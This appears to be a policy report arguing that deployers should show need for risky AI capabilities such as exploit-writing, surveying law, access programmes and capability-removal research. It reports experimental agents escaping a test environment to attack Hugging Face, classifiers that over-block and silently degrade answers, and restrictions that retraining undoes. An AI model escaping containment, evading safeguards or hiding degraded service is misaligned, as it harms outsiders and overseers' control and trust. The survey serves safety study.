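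The rule was slower to end exemptions it had granted. In 1998 manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998), although alternatives were already reaching the European market. To speed up the change, the parties had decided in 1996 that inhaler companies seeking exemptions should have to show that they were working on alternatives and telling doctors and patients about them, as UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) records. Annual use had fallen to about 300 tonnes by 2013, and the manufacturers' association expected 2015 to be the last year of exemptions, according to *SUCCES FOR THE REPLACEMENT OF CFCS BY HFCS IN PHARMACEUTICAL AEROSOLS* (2015).

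The system also depended on governments' cooperation and on sound judgements about alternatives. According to UNEP, Russia told the other parties in 1994 that it intended to keep producing halons. It obtained an exemption for 255 tonnes in 1998. Cousins and colleagues add that methyl bromide, a chemical used in farming, was long left out of the phase-out because people wrongly considered it indispensable.

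To avoid that mistake with PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, Cousins and colleagues propose that regulators ask which uses are essential rather than which chemicals are. Regulators would examine a chemical's function at three levels: what it does in the product, what the product does for its user, and what wider service it supports. In a non-stick pan, PFAS make the surface repel water and oil, the pan keeps food from sticking, and this makes cooking easier. A use is essential only if it is needed at all three levels, so this one is not, because a cook can use cast iron instead.

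For the booking company's agent, the corresponding levels are writing a working attack, confirming a repair and keeping the booking service secure. The company needs secure software and a way to confirm repairs. But if another method confirms repairs well enough, the company has not shown that its agent needs to be able to write attacks, even if that ability correlates strongly with everything else the agent does.

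## Do any AI rules already ask for a showing of need?

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require a deployer to show that it needs a particular dangerous capability. Several laws and standards require or recommend a similar justification for other things, usually the decision to use AI at all or the personal data a system processes. One American state requires its government to justify restrictions on computing.

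| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must justify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Police forces | Each use of live facial recognition in public | Applies since February 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35 | Organisations whose handling of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Their processing of the data | Applies since May 2018 |
| White House memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies | The purpose and expected benefit of "high-impact" AI | Replaced a 2024 memo in April 2025 |
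| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that choose to | Their handling of AI risks, considering non-AI methods | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 (France) | Organisations that want to call an AI service "frugal" | Using AI instead of something that consumes less | Voluntary, published in 2024 |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | State and local government | Restrictions on private computing | Law since April 2025 |

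### Live facial recognition

The strictest of these rules applies to police who want to identify people in public as they walk past a camera. Article 5 of the AI Act bans this "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of three objectives. These are searching for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life; and finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists.

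A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The police force must then complete an impact assessment and convince a judge or an independent authority, with "objective evidence or clear indications", that each use is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit how long and where the system runs and whom it targets. In an emergency the police can start using the system and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they have to stop and delete the data.

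This is a showing of need in most respects. The deployer has the burden of proof, an outsider decides, and the approval covers only the stated use. The booking company's equivalent would be permission to have its agent write one attack on the company's own code to check one serious repair. The Act is less clear about alternatives. Police are supposed to consider the harm that would result from not using the system, but Article 5 does not specify how they should show that officers with a photograph would have failed to find the suspect.

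The rule is also unusually easy to write, because legislators could name one capability and list the few purposes that might justify it. The ability to write attacks has many more legitimate uses, most of them commercial.

### Does the AI Act require a necessity assessment?

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit schemes for AI, makes a much broader claim about the Act. Its *Necessity Assessment*, a draft guide to one part of its audits, states that assessing whether an AI system is necessary is "no longer optional for many systems".

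The EU AI Act has no general requirement that deployers show they need a system. The nearest general duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which applies to some deployers of AI systems classed as high-risk. These are mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who may be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. A welfare office could cover all six points without considering whether its clerks could manage without the system.

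ForHumanity also says the Act becomes fully applicable on 2 August 2026, which is too early. The original timetable already left some rules until 2027, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone Article 27 and most other duties for this class of high-risk AI to December 2027. Even then, the booking company would not have to carry out the assessment, because software maintenance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

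The guide also relies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows limits on rights only where they are necessary. But the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to governments applying EU law. It does not generally oblige a private company to justify its choice of software.

The Act does contain one narrow duty that closely resembles a showing of need. Under Article 10(5), as passed in 2024, a developer may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias in a high-risk system only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The developer must record why it needed the sensitive data and could not have achieved the same result without them. The alternative here is a safer set of data rather than a safer model, but the comparison is the same.

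#### A stricter private standard

ForHumanity's own scheme goes well beyond the law. Before an organisation that wants its certificate develops or buys a system, it has to show that no less intrusive method could achieve the same result with "comparable effectiveness". It has to document the alternatives it rejected, with objective evidence, and choose the simplest technology that will do. According to ForHumanity, "mere convenience or cost-effectiveness is not a sufficient justification" for anything more complex. The Justice Department took nearly the opposite view in its June 2026 opinion on hiring tests, under which a practice that is merely convenient would be acceptable.

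The organisation also has to reconsider its choice if the system's performance later falls below that of an alternative it turned down. This rule would be useful for the booking company because developers keep improving their filtered agents, so a good reason to reject the filtered version in January might no longer apply by June.

The scheme is voluntary, however, and was designed mainly to protect privacy and other individual rights. Its assessment form requires the exercise for systems that use personal data but only recommends it for others. If the booking company's agent worked on source code and never used customers' records, the company could skip the assessment.

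### Necessity in data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, applies to private companies in every industry. Under Article 35, an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must assess "the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations in relation to the purposes". Article 5 limits the data to what is necessary and requires the organisation to show that it complies.

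The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted necessity strictly. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Meta argued that it had to combine data from its services and other websites to give Facebook users the personalised service in their contracts. The Court replied that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to a main purpose of the contract, not just useful, and that there must be "no workable, less intrusive alternatives". It doubted that Meta could meet this standard, because people can use a social network without personalised content, but left the final decision to the German courts.

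A rule requiring AI deployers to show need would apply almost exactly this standard. The Court distinguished usefulness from need, and it did not let Meta establish need by writing personalisation into its description of the service. By the same reasoning, the booking company could not establish need by including working attacks in its description of software maintenance.

But the law protects people whose data an organisation processes, and the people at risk from an agent that writes attacks are mostly strangers to the company. If the agent reads customers' records while fixing a bug, the company has to justify that access. Data minimisation gives the company no reason to choose an agent that cannot write attacks.

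### AI or something simpler?

Other rules are less specific about rights and concern whether an organisation should use AI at all. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which set conditions for federal agencies' use of AI that could affect people's safety or rights. An agency was supposed to analyse the expected benefits and show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

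The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI. Agencies still have to complete an impact assessment that sets out the system's purpose and expected benefit, and each agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in particular cases.

Even the 2024 wording was weaker than a requirement to show need, because an agency could meet the "better suited" standard if AI did the job slightly better than its existing method. Both memos also cover the system as a whole, so an agency that proved AI was the best way to maintain its software would not have had to explain why it chose an agent that could attack other people's software.

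The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is more open-ended. It recommends that organisations take account of "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when deciding how to manage a system's risks, but does not specify how good an alternative must be before an organisation should prefer it.

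A French specification from 2024 has the most demanding wording of the three. The standards body AFNOR and the environment ministry developed it to reduce AI's environmental impact. An organisation can describe a service as "frugal" only if it has questioned the objective and demonstrated that it needs AI, rather than a solution that consumes less, to achieve it. A company that wanted to use the word for an AI service that sorts customers' emails would have to consider whether anyone needs the emails sorted and whether a few keyword rules would be enough.

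The specification compares options by the resources they use, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are. A small model trained to write attacks could use far less electricity than a large model that refuses to. A rule about risky capabilities could borrow the French requirement to demonstrate a need, but it would have to compare the alternatives by the harm they could do.

### Unlawfulness by default

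In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) develop their earlier proposal for "unlawfulness by default" into a licensing scheme. It would be illegal to sell a high-risk system until its provider had satisfied a public authority that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices. For example, providers might have to demonstrate a system's basic fairness, accuracy and validity once it was used by or affected more than a million people. The public could see the provider's justification, or a summary of it, so that people harmed by the system could challenge it. They criticise the draft AI Act for keeping the equivalent documents confidential.

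Need is not one of the paper's five points. The paper's longer account of what makes an automated decision legal does include necessity, but there it concerns data. An employer using software to find the best applicant does not need to know applicants' religion or whether they might take maternity leave, so it should not collect this information. The paper also treats the GDPR's impact assessment as a duty to prove necessity. It cites Article 35(7)(d) for this duty, which is actually in Article 35(7)(b); Article 35(7)(d) is about measures to reduce risk.

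The proposal could also affect risky capabilities indirectly, because it would require a provider to make clear that its algorithm was not developed for another purpose, such as a military one, and then adapted. A general-purpose model has no single original purpose, so the developer of the booking company's agent would struggle to meet this condition, while the developer of a narrow maintenance agent could meet it easily. The condition would therefore favour narrow systems even where a company needed a general one.

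#### Why ask before deployment?

Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators who wait until a system is in use face a bad choice. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a chatbot used as a companion. The loss distressed some users who had come to depend on these systems, but leaving them running would have exposed people to other harms.

The same argument applies to need. Suppose the booking company uses its unfiltered agent for two years, drops its older testing tools and hires engineers who have never worked without it. The engineers could then truthfully testify that they cannot maintain the software without working attacks. Their testimony would reflect how the company had organised its work, but it would be hard to distinguish from evidence that the work had always required the capability.

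Before the GDPR, an EU directive let national authorities approve risky uses of data in advance. Italy required such approval for sensitive data, and France required it for some processing of genetic and biometric data. The GDPR has no general requirement for prior authorisation and relies much more on organisations assessing themselves.

### What frontier developers promise

The companies that build the most capable models have made many commitments about dangerous capabilities, but these concern safety rather than need. Their frameworks typically set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the release of a model that reached the "High" level in cybersecurity only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Safety cases have the same aim.

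In principle, a developer could meet these commitments and sell an attack-writing agent to every booking company in the world.

Recent laws reinforce this approach. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, calls for outside safety checks. But it has no mandatory timeline or penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

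#### Programmes for vetted users

Programmes that give selected users stronger cyber models come closer to a test of need, because the developer must decide who should get the capability. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let chosen organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to secure their software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

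Anthropic mostly chose organisations for the importance of the software they protect. This resembles the first condition of the Montreal Protocol's essential-use rule, that a use be critical for society. The second condition, that no adequate alternative exists, had no clear counterpart, because partners did not have to show that an ordinary model had missed flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

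OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is open to many more people. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and security researchers who want more permissive models can apply separately. In April, OpenAI gave users who had passed further checks access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests.

These checks help establish an applicant's identity and that it works in cyber defence. This is mainly evidence about safety, because a verified security engineer is less likely to misuse the model than an anonymous customer. The penetration-testing firm and the booking company might both pass, although only the testing firm clearly needs to write attacks. A developer might still have good reason to admit both, since strict entry rules could exclude small companies that have weak security and nobody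 to prepare an application.

### When the government has to justify itself

Montana's Right to Compute Act reverses the burden by requiring the government to show need. Government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes "must be limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similarly worded standard when a government restricts a fundamental right, and it is difficult to meet.

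If a Montana agency wanted the booking company to prove that it needed an unfiltered agent, the agency might first have to prove that its own rule was necessary. It would have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as monitoring or identity checks, would not protect the public as well.

The Act restrains government, so a developer can still refuse to sell the company an unfiltered agent. The legislature can also override the Act with a later statute. And the Act itself requires deployers that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards such as NIST's framework. Montana's power companies might therefore have more reason than most to consider non-AI alternatives.

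### The lawsuit against frontier developers

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, are trying to restrict AI capabilities through existing law. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They argue that the companies do not fully understand their models and have no realistic plan to prevent the models from causing harm.

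EconoTimes reports that the groups want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. They also want to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into stronger ones. Such an order would apply whatever the system was for, even if a hospital could prove it needed a stronger model to protect its network.

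The groups also had to show that they could sue without waiting for a catastrophe. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have been injured and have lost money or property. These groups allege that they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. This may therefore be one way for organisations to act on behalf of people who do not know they are at risk.

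#### Weighing usefulness against harm

The law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, but California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to the public. Axelrad (2025), in *'Unfairness' in consumer protection cases*, describes three approaches:

- Some courts weigh "the utility of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm".
- Others apply a rule from disputes between competitors, which protects conduct that the legislature has authorised.
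- A third group uses a federal test, under which the injury must be substantial, not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves.

The state's Supreme Court declined to choose between them in *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), a dispute over emergency-room fees. But it treated the existing rules on hospital prices as relevant to whether the hospital had acted unfairly. AI companies might similarly argue that California already regulates frontier models, so a court should not add a ban.

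The groups may be arguing public nuisance as well as unfairness. Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems. This resembles California's definition of a public nuisance, and courts in nuisance cases also weigh the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct.

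This kind of balancing, like the justification principle for radiation, can allow a capability that nobody needs. Suppose the unfiltered agent is worth $500,000 a year to the booking company and causes an average of $50,000 a year in harm to outsiders. The filtered agent is worth $490,000 and causes $5,000 in harm.

| Agent | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
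| Filtered | $490,000 | $5,000 | $485,000 |

The ability to write attacks, which the filtered agent lacks, adds $10,000 in benefit and $45,000 in harm. A court would miss this if it considered only the unfiltered agent, whose total benefit is ten times its total harm. In a civil suit, the plaintiffs would normally have to bring up the filtered agent. The groups suing the AI companies would have to prove that the harm outweighs the usefulness, and the companies would not have to prove that any particular customer needs a stronger model.

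California's Attorney General has separately sued OpenAI under the same law and the state's public nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.

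That allegation is about safety, and OpenAI could lose even if it had an excellent reason for the tests. A developer may have to remove safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, because a model that refuses to attack will score badly on a hacking test. But if OpenAI had been required to show need, it would first have had to explain why the test needed hundreds of agents and why a smaller one would not have measured the same thing.

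## Can the useful work be done without the risky capability?

A deployer shows need by comparing its AI system with a restricted alternative, so the requirement is a real test only if such an alternative can exist. If every agent that maintains software well can also write attacks, the booking company can show need no matter how little its work depends on writing attacks.

Developers can try to keep a capability from forming during training, remove it afterwards, or leave it in place and block its use. Deployers can limit what an agent can access or choose a weaker agent.

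A restriction has to hold better when the company using the model controls its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that uses an agent over the internet normally can't change them, but one that downloads an *open-weight* model can train it further, which may bring a missing capability back.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, and they learn little about subjects the text doesn't cover. Developers can therefore limit what a model learns about a hazardous subject by filtering out documents about it before training.

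O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology related to weapons. They listed specialist terms from about 24,000 documents. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text.

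The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no visible loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading. The missing knowledge was also slow to return, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of hazardous biology, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training.

Such filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 44% of the documents O'Brien's team flagged were hazardous. A model trained without the harmless ones may be worse at legitimate biology.

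Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary science, code and prose did not fall significantly, but stricter filters hurt performance, mainly in chemistry and biology. The team did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

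A more precise filter can remove more of a subject with less damage to other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as the nearby subject worth keeping. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

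An ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as that filtered model. When Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents instead, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power to match the filtered model.

### Removing a capability after training

Filtering means training a new model, which is very expensive for the largest ones. *Unlearning* methods instead adjust a finished model to make it worse at one thing while preserving its other abilities.

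The most thorough recent test had discouraging results. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove the ability to program in Perl from a model with 8 billion weights while keeping its skill in Python and Bash. They measured its skill in all three languages by running the programs it wrote.

When the researchers edited every layer of the network, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly and then fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right point. In three of five later runs, Bash performance fell by more than the allowed 10 percentage points before Perl reached its target. The researchers then added Bash to the material meant to preserve other skills, but all five new runs still damaged Bash performance before Perl reached its target.

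Editing a single layer did less damage to other capabilities. In all five runs, the model lost about half its Perl performance and the other damage stayed within the limits. But retraining on eight examples restored at least half of what each model had lost. No method Proud and Fram tested both removed a capability without damaging related ones and withstood retraining.

A deployer could even restore a capability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless encyclopedia articles. If the ability to write attacks returns as easily as hazardous biology knowledge, the booking company could restore it just by adapting an open-weight agent to its own code.

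### Confining a capability to removable parts

Developers can also reserve part of a network for a hazardous subject during training and delete that part later. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. General learning slowed by 6%. At the same level of biology loss, their model kept more of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and other nearby subjects than models trained on filtered data did. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, about the same as for the filtered models and seven times as much as for a model that had unlearned it.

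*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general part of the network. The developer can later delete any combination of modules, so four modules give 16 versions of one model.

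That would be very useful for showing that a risky capability is needed. The booking company could compare two agents that differ only in the module for that capability. A comparison with an older or smaller model would not be fair, because such models differ in other ways too.

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, treating four topics as removable. Each score in the table is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text as well as the model being tested. A score of 0.77 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did 77% of the way through training.

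| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores on removed topics stay fairly high because all the stories share most of their language. Retraining almost completely reversed the effects of unlearning but only partly reversed those of the other two methods.

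A larger experiment used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removable subjects, and GRAM again performed about as well as filtering. When half the training text had no subject labels, GRAM did much better. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabelled hazardous text through. The gap in performance between kept and removed subjects also widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues add that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects.

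Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while most ordinary code went into the general part of the model. Deleting the module would remove some knowledge of that research, but the experiments do not show that the model would then be unable to write an attack.

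### Why software security is harder to separate than biology

Hazardous biology is fairly specialised. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A model trained without those documents can still do most of the work that people want from it.

Useful work cannot always be fully separated from a risky capability. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A filtered model might therefore be inadequate for a vaccine laboratory, although a hospital's appointments desk would notice no difference.

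In software security, repairing a flaw and exploiting it involve mostly the same work. An engineer has to find the faulty code, work out what triggers it and understand what goes wrong before repairing it, and an attacker has to do much the same before exploiting it. If a developer removed these shared skills from its agent, the agent would get worse at repairs. If the developer removed only the agent's ability to write the attack, which is the final step, a skilled attacker could still use the agent to find flaws.

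Writing attacks also relies on a general ability to read and write code, which is what the booking company is paying for. This may be why Beam could still carry out some attacks after its developers withheld attack code and malware. In the Perl experiments, unlearning Perl also damaged the ability to use Bash, a separate language, so unlearning how to exploit flaws would probably damage the ability to find and fix them.

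None of these experiments directly compares the two fields. Roland and colleagues averaged their results across subjects. Most of the biology tests used multiple-choice questions, which measure factual knowledge but not the practical skill that making a weapon also requires. Biology may therefore look easier to separate partly because researchers have tested it in an easier way.

Proud and Fram suggest a different approach for future work, which is to disrupt a model's ability to link the steps of an attack while leaving each skill intact. This may be possible because serious biological and cyber attacks both involve many steps. Until such a method works, the restricted alternative in software security will usually be a model that can write attacks but is blocked from doing so.

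### Blocking and rerouting requests

A developer that runs its own model can screen requests with a classifier, a program trained to recognise hazardous ones, and either refuse flagged requests or pass them to a weaker model. Performance on other requests does not change, so the legitimate users who lose out are those whose requests the classifier flags by mistake.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards of this kind in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model, the company's next most capable, may answer instead. Anthropic says general users still get "the vast majority" of Fable 5's capabilities, and that it is working to reduce mistaken flags.

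The classifiers were too sensitive at first. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". They affected biologists, among others, though approved researchers could use an unrestricted version.

Two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, can pass flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger the switch without typing anything suspicious. If the booking company's agent opened a bug report that described an attack, a weaker model might take over in the middle of the repair. The company would have to run the filtered agent on its own work to find out how often this happens and whether it makes the repairs worse.

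It could do that only if the switch were visible. According to Silicon Canals, Fable 5 at first gave users worse answers, without notice, when they asked for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic later agreed to make these limits visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". If the limit were hidden, the booking company could not tell whether its agent had failed because the task required attack-writing or because a classifier had made a mistake.

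Blocking leaves the capability in the weights. Roland and colleagues note that determined users can sometimes get around refusals and classifiers, and that developers have to retune them for every release. Further training is less of a concern while the developer controls the weights.

### Limiting tools and permissions

The booking company can also restrict what its agent can access. Computer security has long had a need test for permissions, the principle of *least privilege*, under which a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires.

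The agent could work on a test copy of the booking software, without passwords to the live system or a connection to outside networks. Updating outside libraries is part of its job, but an engineer could download approved versions for it. These limits might slow some repairs, but they would not affect the agent's programming skill.

Tool limits would not remove the agent's ability to write attacks either. It could still write an attack in the test copy, and someone could take that attack elsewhere. Tool limits are therefore mainly evidence for a safety case, and an agent with only these limits is a weak example of a restricted alternative.

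Tools matter more when a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because they can supply it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of biology papers that contained the answers to hazardous questions, the models answered those questions well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested worked when they combined the summaries with further training.

A developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else. A vaccine laboratory could then get the knowledge it needs without the developer having to train a second model.

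### Using a smaller or older model

The simplest restricted alternative is a weaker model. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited far fewer known flaws than Claude Mythos Preview. But abilities tend to rise together, so a weaker model will usually be worse at maintenance too.

How much a company loses by using a less capable model depends on the work. Anthropic uses Opus models as substitutes, which suggests that it considers them good enough for many of the legitimate requests its classifiers flag, but that is a developer's judgement rather than a measurement. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. A company that used them would give up at most about a year of progress, and businesses were already maintaining software with the best models of a year ago.

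The booking company's records could be the best evidence. If an older agent maintained the same software acceptably last year, it is much like the SEPTA officers who failed the run and still did their jobs. The company could reply that attackers now have stronger models too, so repairs that were fast enough last year are too slow today. That would be a good argument if the company could show that attackers were exploiting flaws before the older agent could fix them.

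An older model is also not necessarily safe. If it is open-weight, someone can train it to be better at attacks. A small model built for hacking may also be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

### Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

Nearly all of these restrictions cost some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

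value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

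Suppose a coding agent receives a million legitimate security requests a year, worth $2 each, and 100 malicious ones that each cause $20,000 in harm. The benefit and the harm each total $2 million, so the value ratio is 1. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests, but half of the attackers it stops find another way to do the same damage, so it prevents $900,000 in harm.

| Restriction | Legitimate requests caught | Value lost on each | Total value lost | Harm prevented ÷ value lost |
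|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter that blocks | 5% | 100% | $100,000 | 9 |
| Imprecise filter that blocks | 30% | 100% | $600,000 | 1.5 |
| Imprecise filter that reroutes | 30% | 20% | $120,000 | 7.5 |

Filters for software security are likely to be imprecise, because attackers and defenders can make the same request. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a request for the best ways to hack a network, which could come from a criminal or from a professional looking for weaknesses to fix. In the table, rerouting recovers most of the lost value, but only on the assumption that the weaker model handles legitimate requests nearly as well and gives attackers no help.

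In practice, nobody knows the number of misuses or the harm they cause with anything like this precision. The number of legitimate requests that a filter catches and the quality of the weaker model's answers are easier to measure.

A restriction can also exempt people who need what it blocks. For AI systems that design drugs, Anderljung and Hazell suggest withholding compounds above a certain toxicity, with an approval process for researchers developing countermeasures. A similar exemption could help with the imprecise filter. If penetration-testing firms and others with a real need bore $300,000 of the $600,000 loss, exempting them would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 3, provided no attackers obtained the exemption.

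## What would a convincing showing consist of?

A penetration-testing firm that wants an exemption from a filter has to show that its work requires what the filter blocks. No published protocol appears to cover such a study, but employers that validate a test already follow most of the necessary steps. For the booking company, the study could go as follows:

1. The company lists the tasks that make up "maintain the booking software", using a year of its own records. It notes how often each type of task comes up and what happens when someone gets it wrong.
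2. It names the risky capability, which is writing working attacks, and the types of task that it believes require it, with a reason for each.
3. Before testing anything, it decides what counts as completing a task and how much worse the filtered agent may perform.
4. It gives the unfiltered agent and the best restricted alternative the same random sample of tasks.
5. Engineers examine the tasks that only one agent completed and work out why the other failed.
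6. The company gets the capability only for the types of task that turned out to require it.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, sketch a similar protocol for organisations considering predictive algorithms, such as one that estimates which children are at risk of neglect. They argue that, for its use to be justified, an algorithm must at least do what it is supposed to do, respect the values of the people it affects and stay reliable as conditions change. Under their protocol, an organisation describes the decision, answers questions about validity and then weighs any weaknesses against the expected benefits. They criticise checklists for confirming that a team has finished every step before release, because these are designed on the assumption that release will follow and leave out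 whether an algorithm is appropriate for the setting at all.

Coston and colleagues also warn that their protocol cannot justify an algorithm by itself. Similarly, the booking company could complete all six steps and still lack a safety case. Showing that a capability is needed is easy to confuse with showing that it is safe, because both can rely on a comparison. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is an existing human or automated system. That comparison concerns risk, whereas the booking company's study compares how well two agents do the work.

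### What the evidence would look like

Content evidence would show that the sampled tasks represent the company's work. Most published benchmarks could not provide it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and about 17% used random sampling. The booking company can do better by drawing real repairs at random from its records. It should include extra examples of rare but serious tasks, then weight them by how often they actually occur when it calculates the average.

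The sample should also leave out work that engineers would never give to an agent. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), Truong, Johnson and colleagues built a test for chatbots that school social workers use to reflect on what they see in classrooms. For comparison, they also had an AI model write prompts from just a short description and a few examples. The social workers found both sets of situations realistic, but several said the simpler method often produced isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. One social worker said they would usually look for a larger pattern before consulting a chatbot, and that a situation needing immediate action should never go to one.

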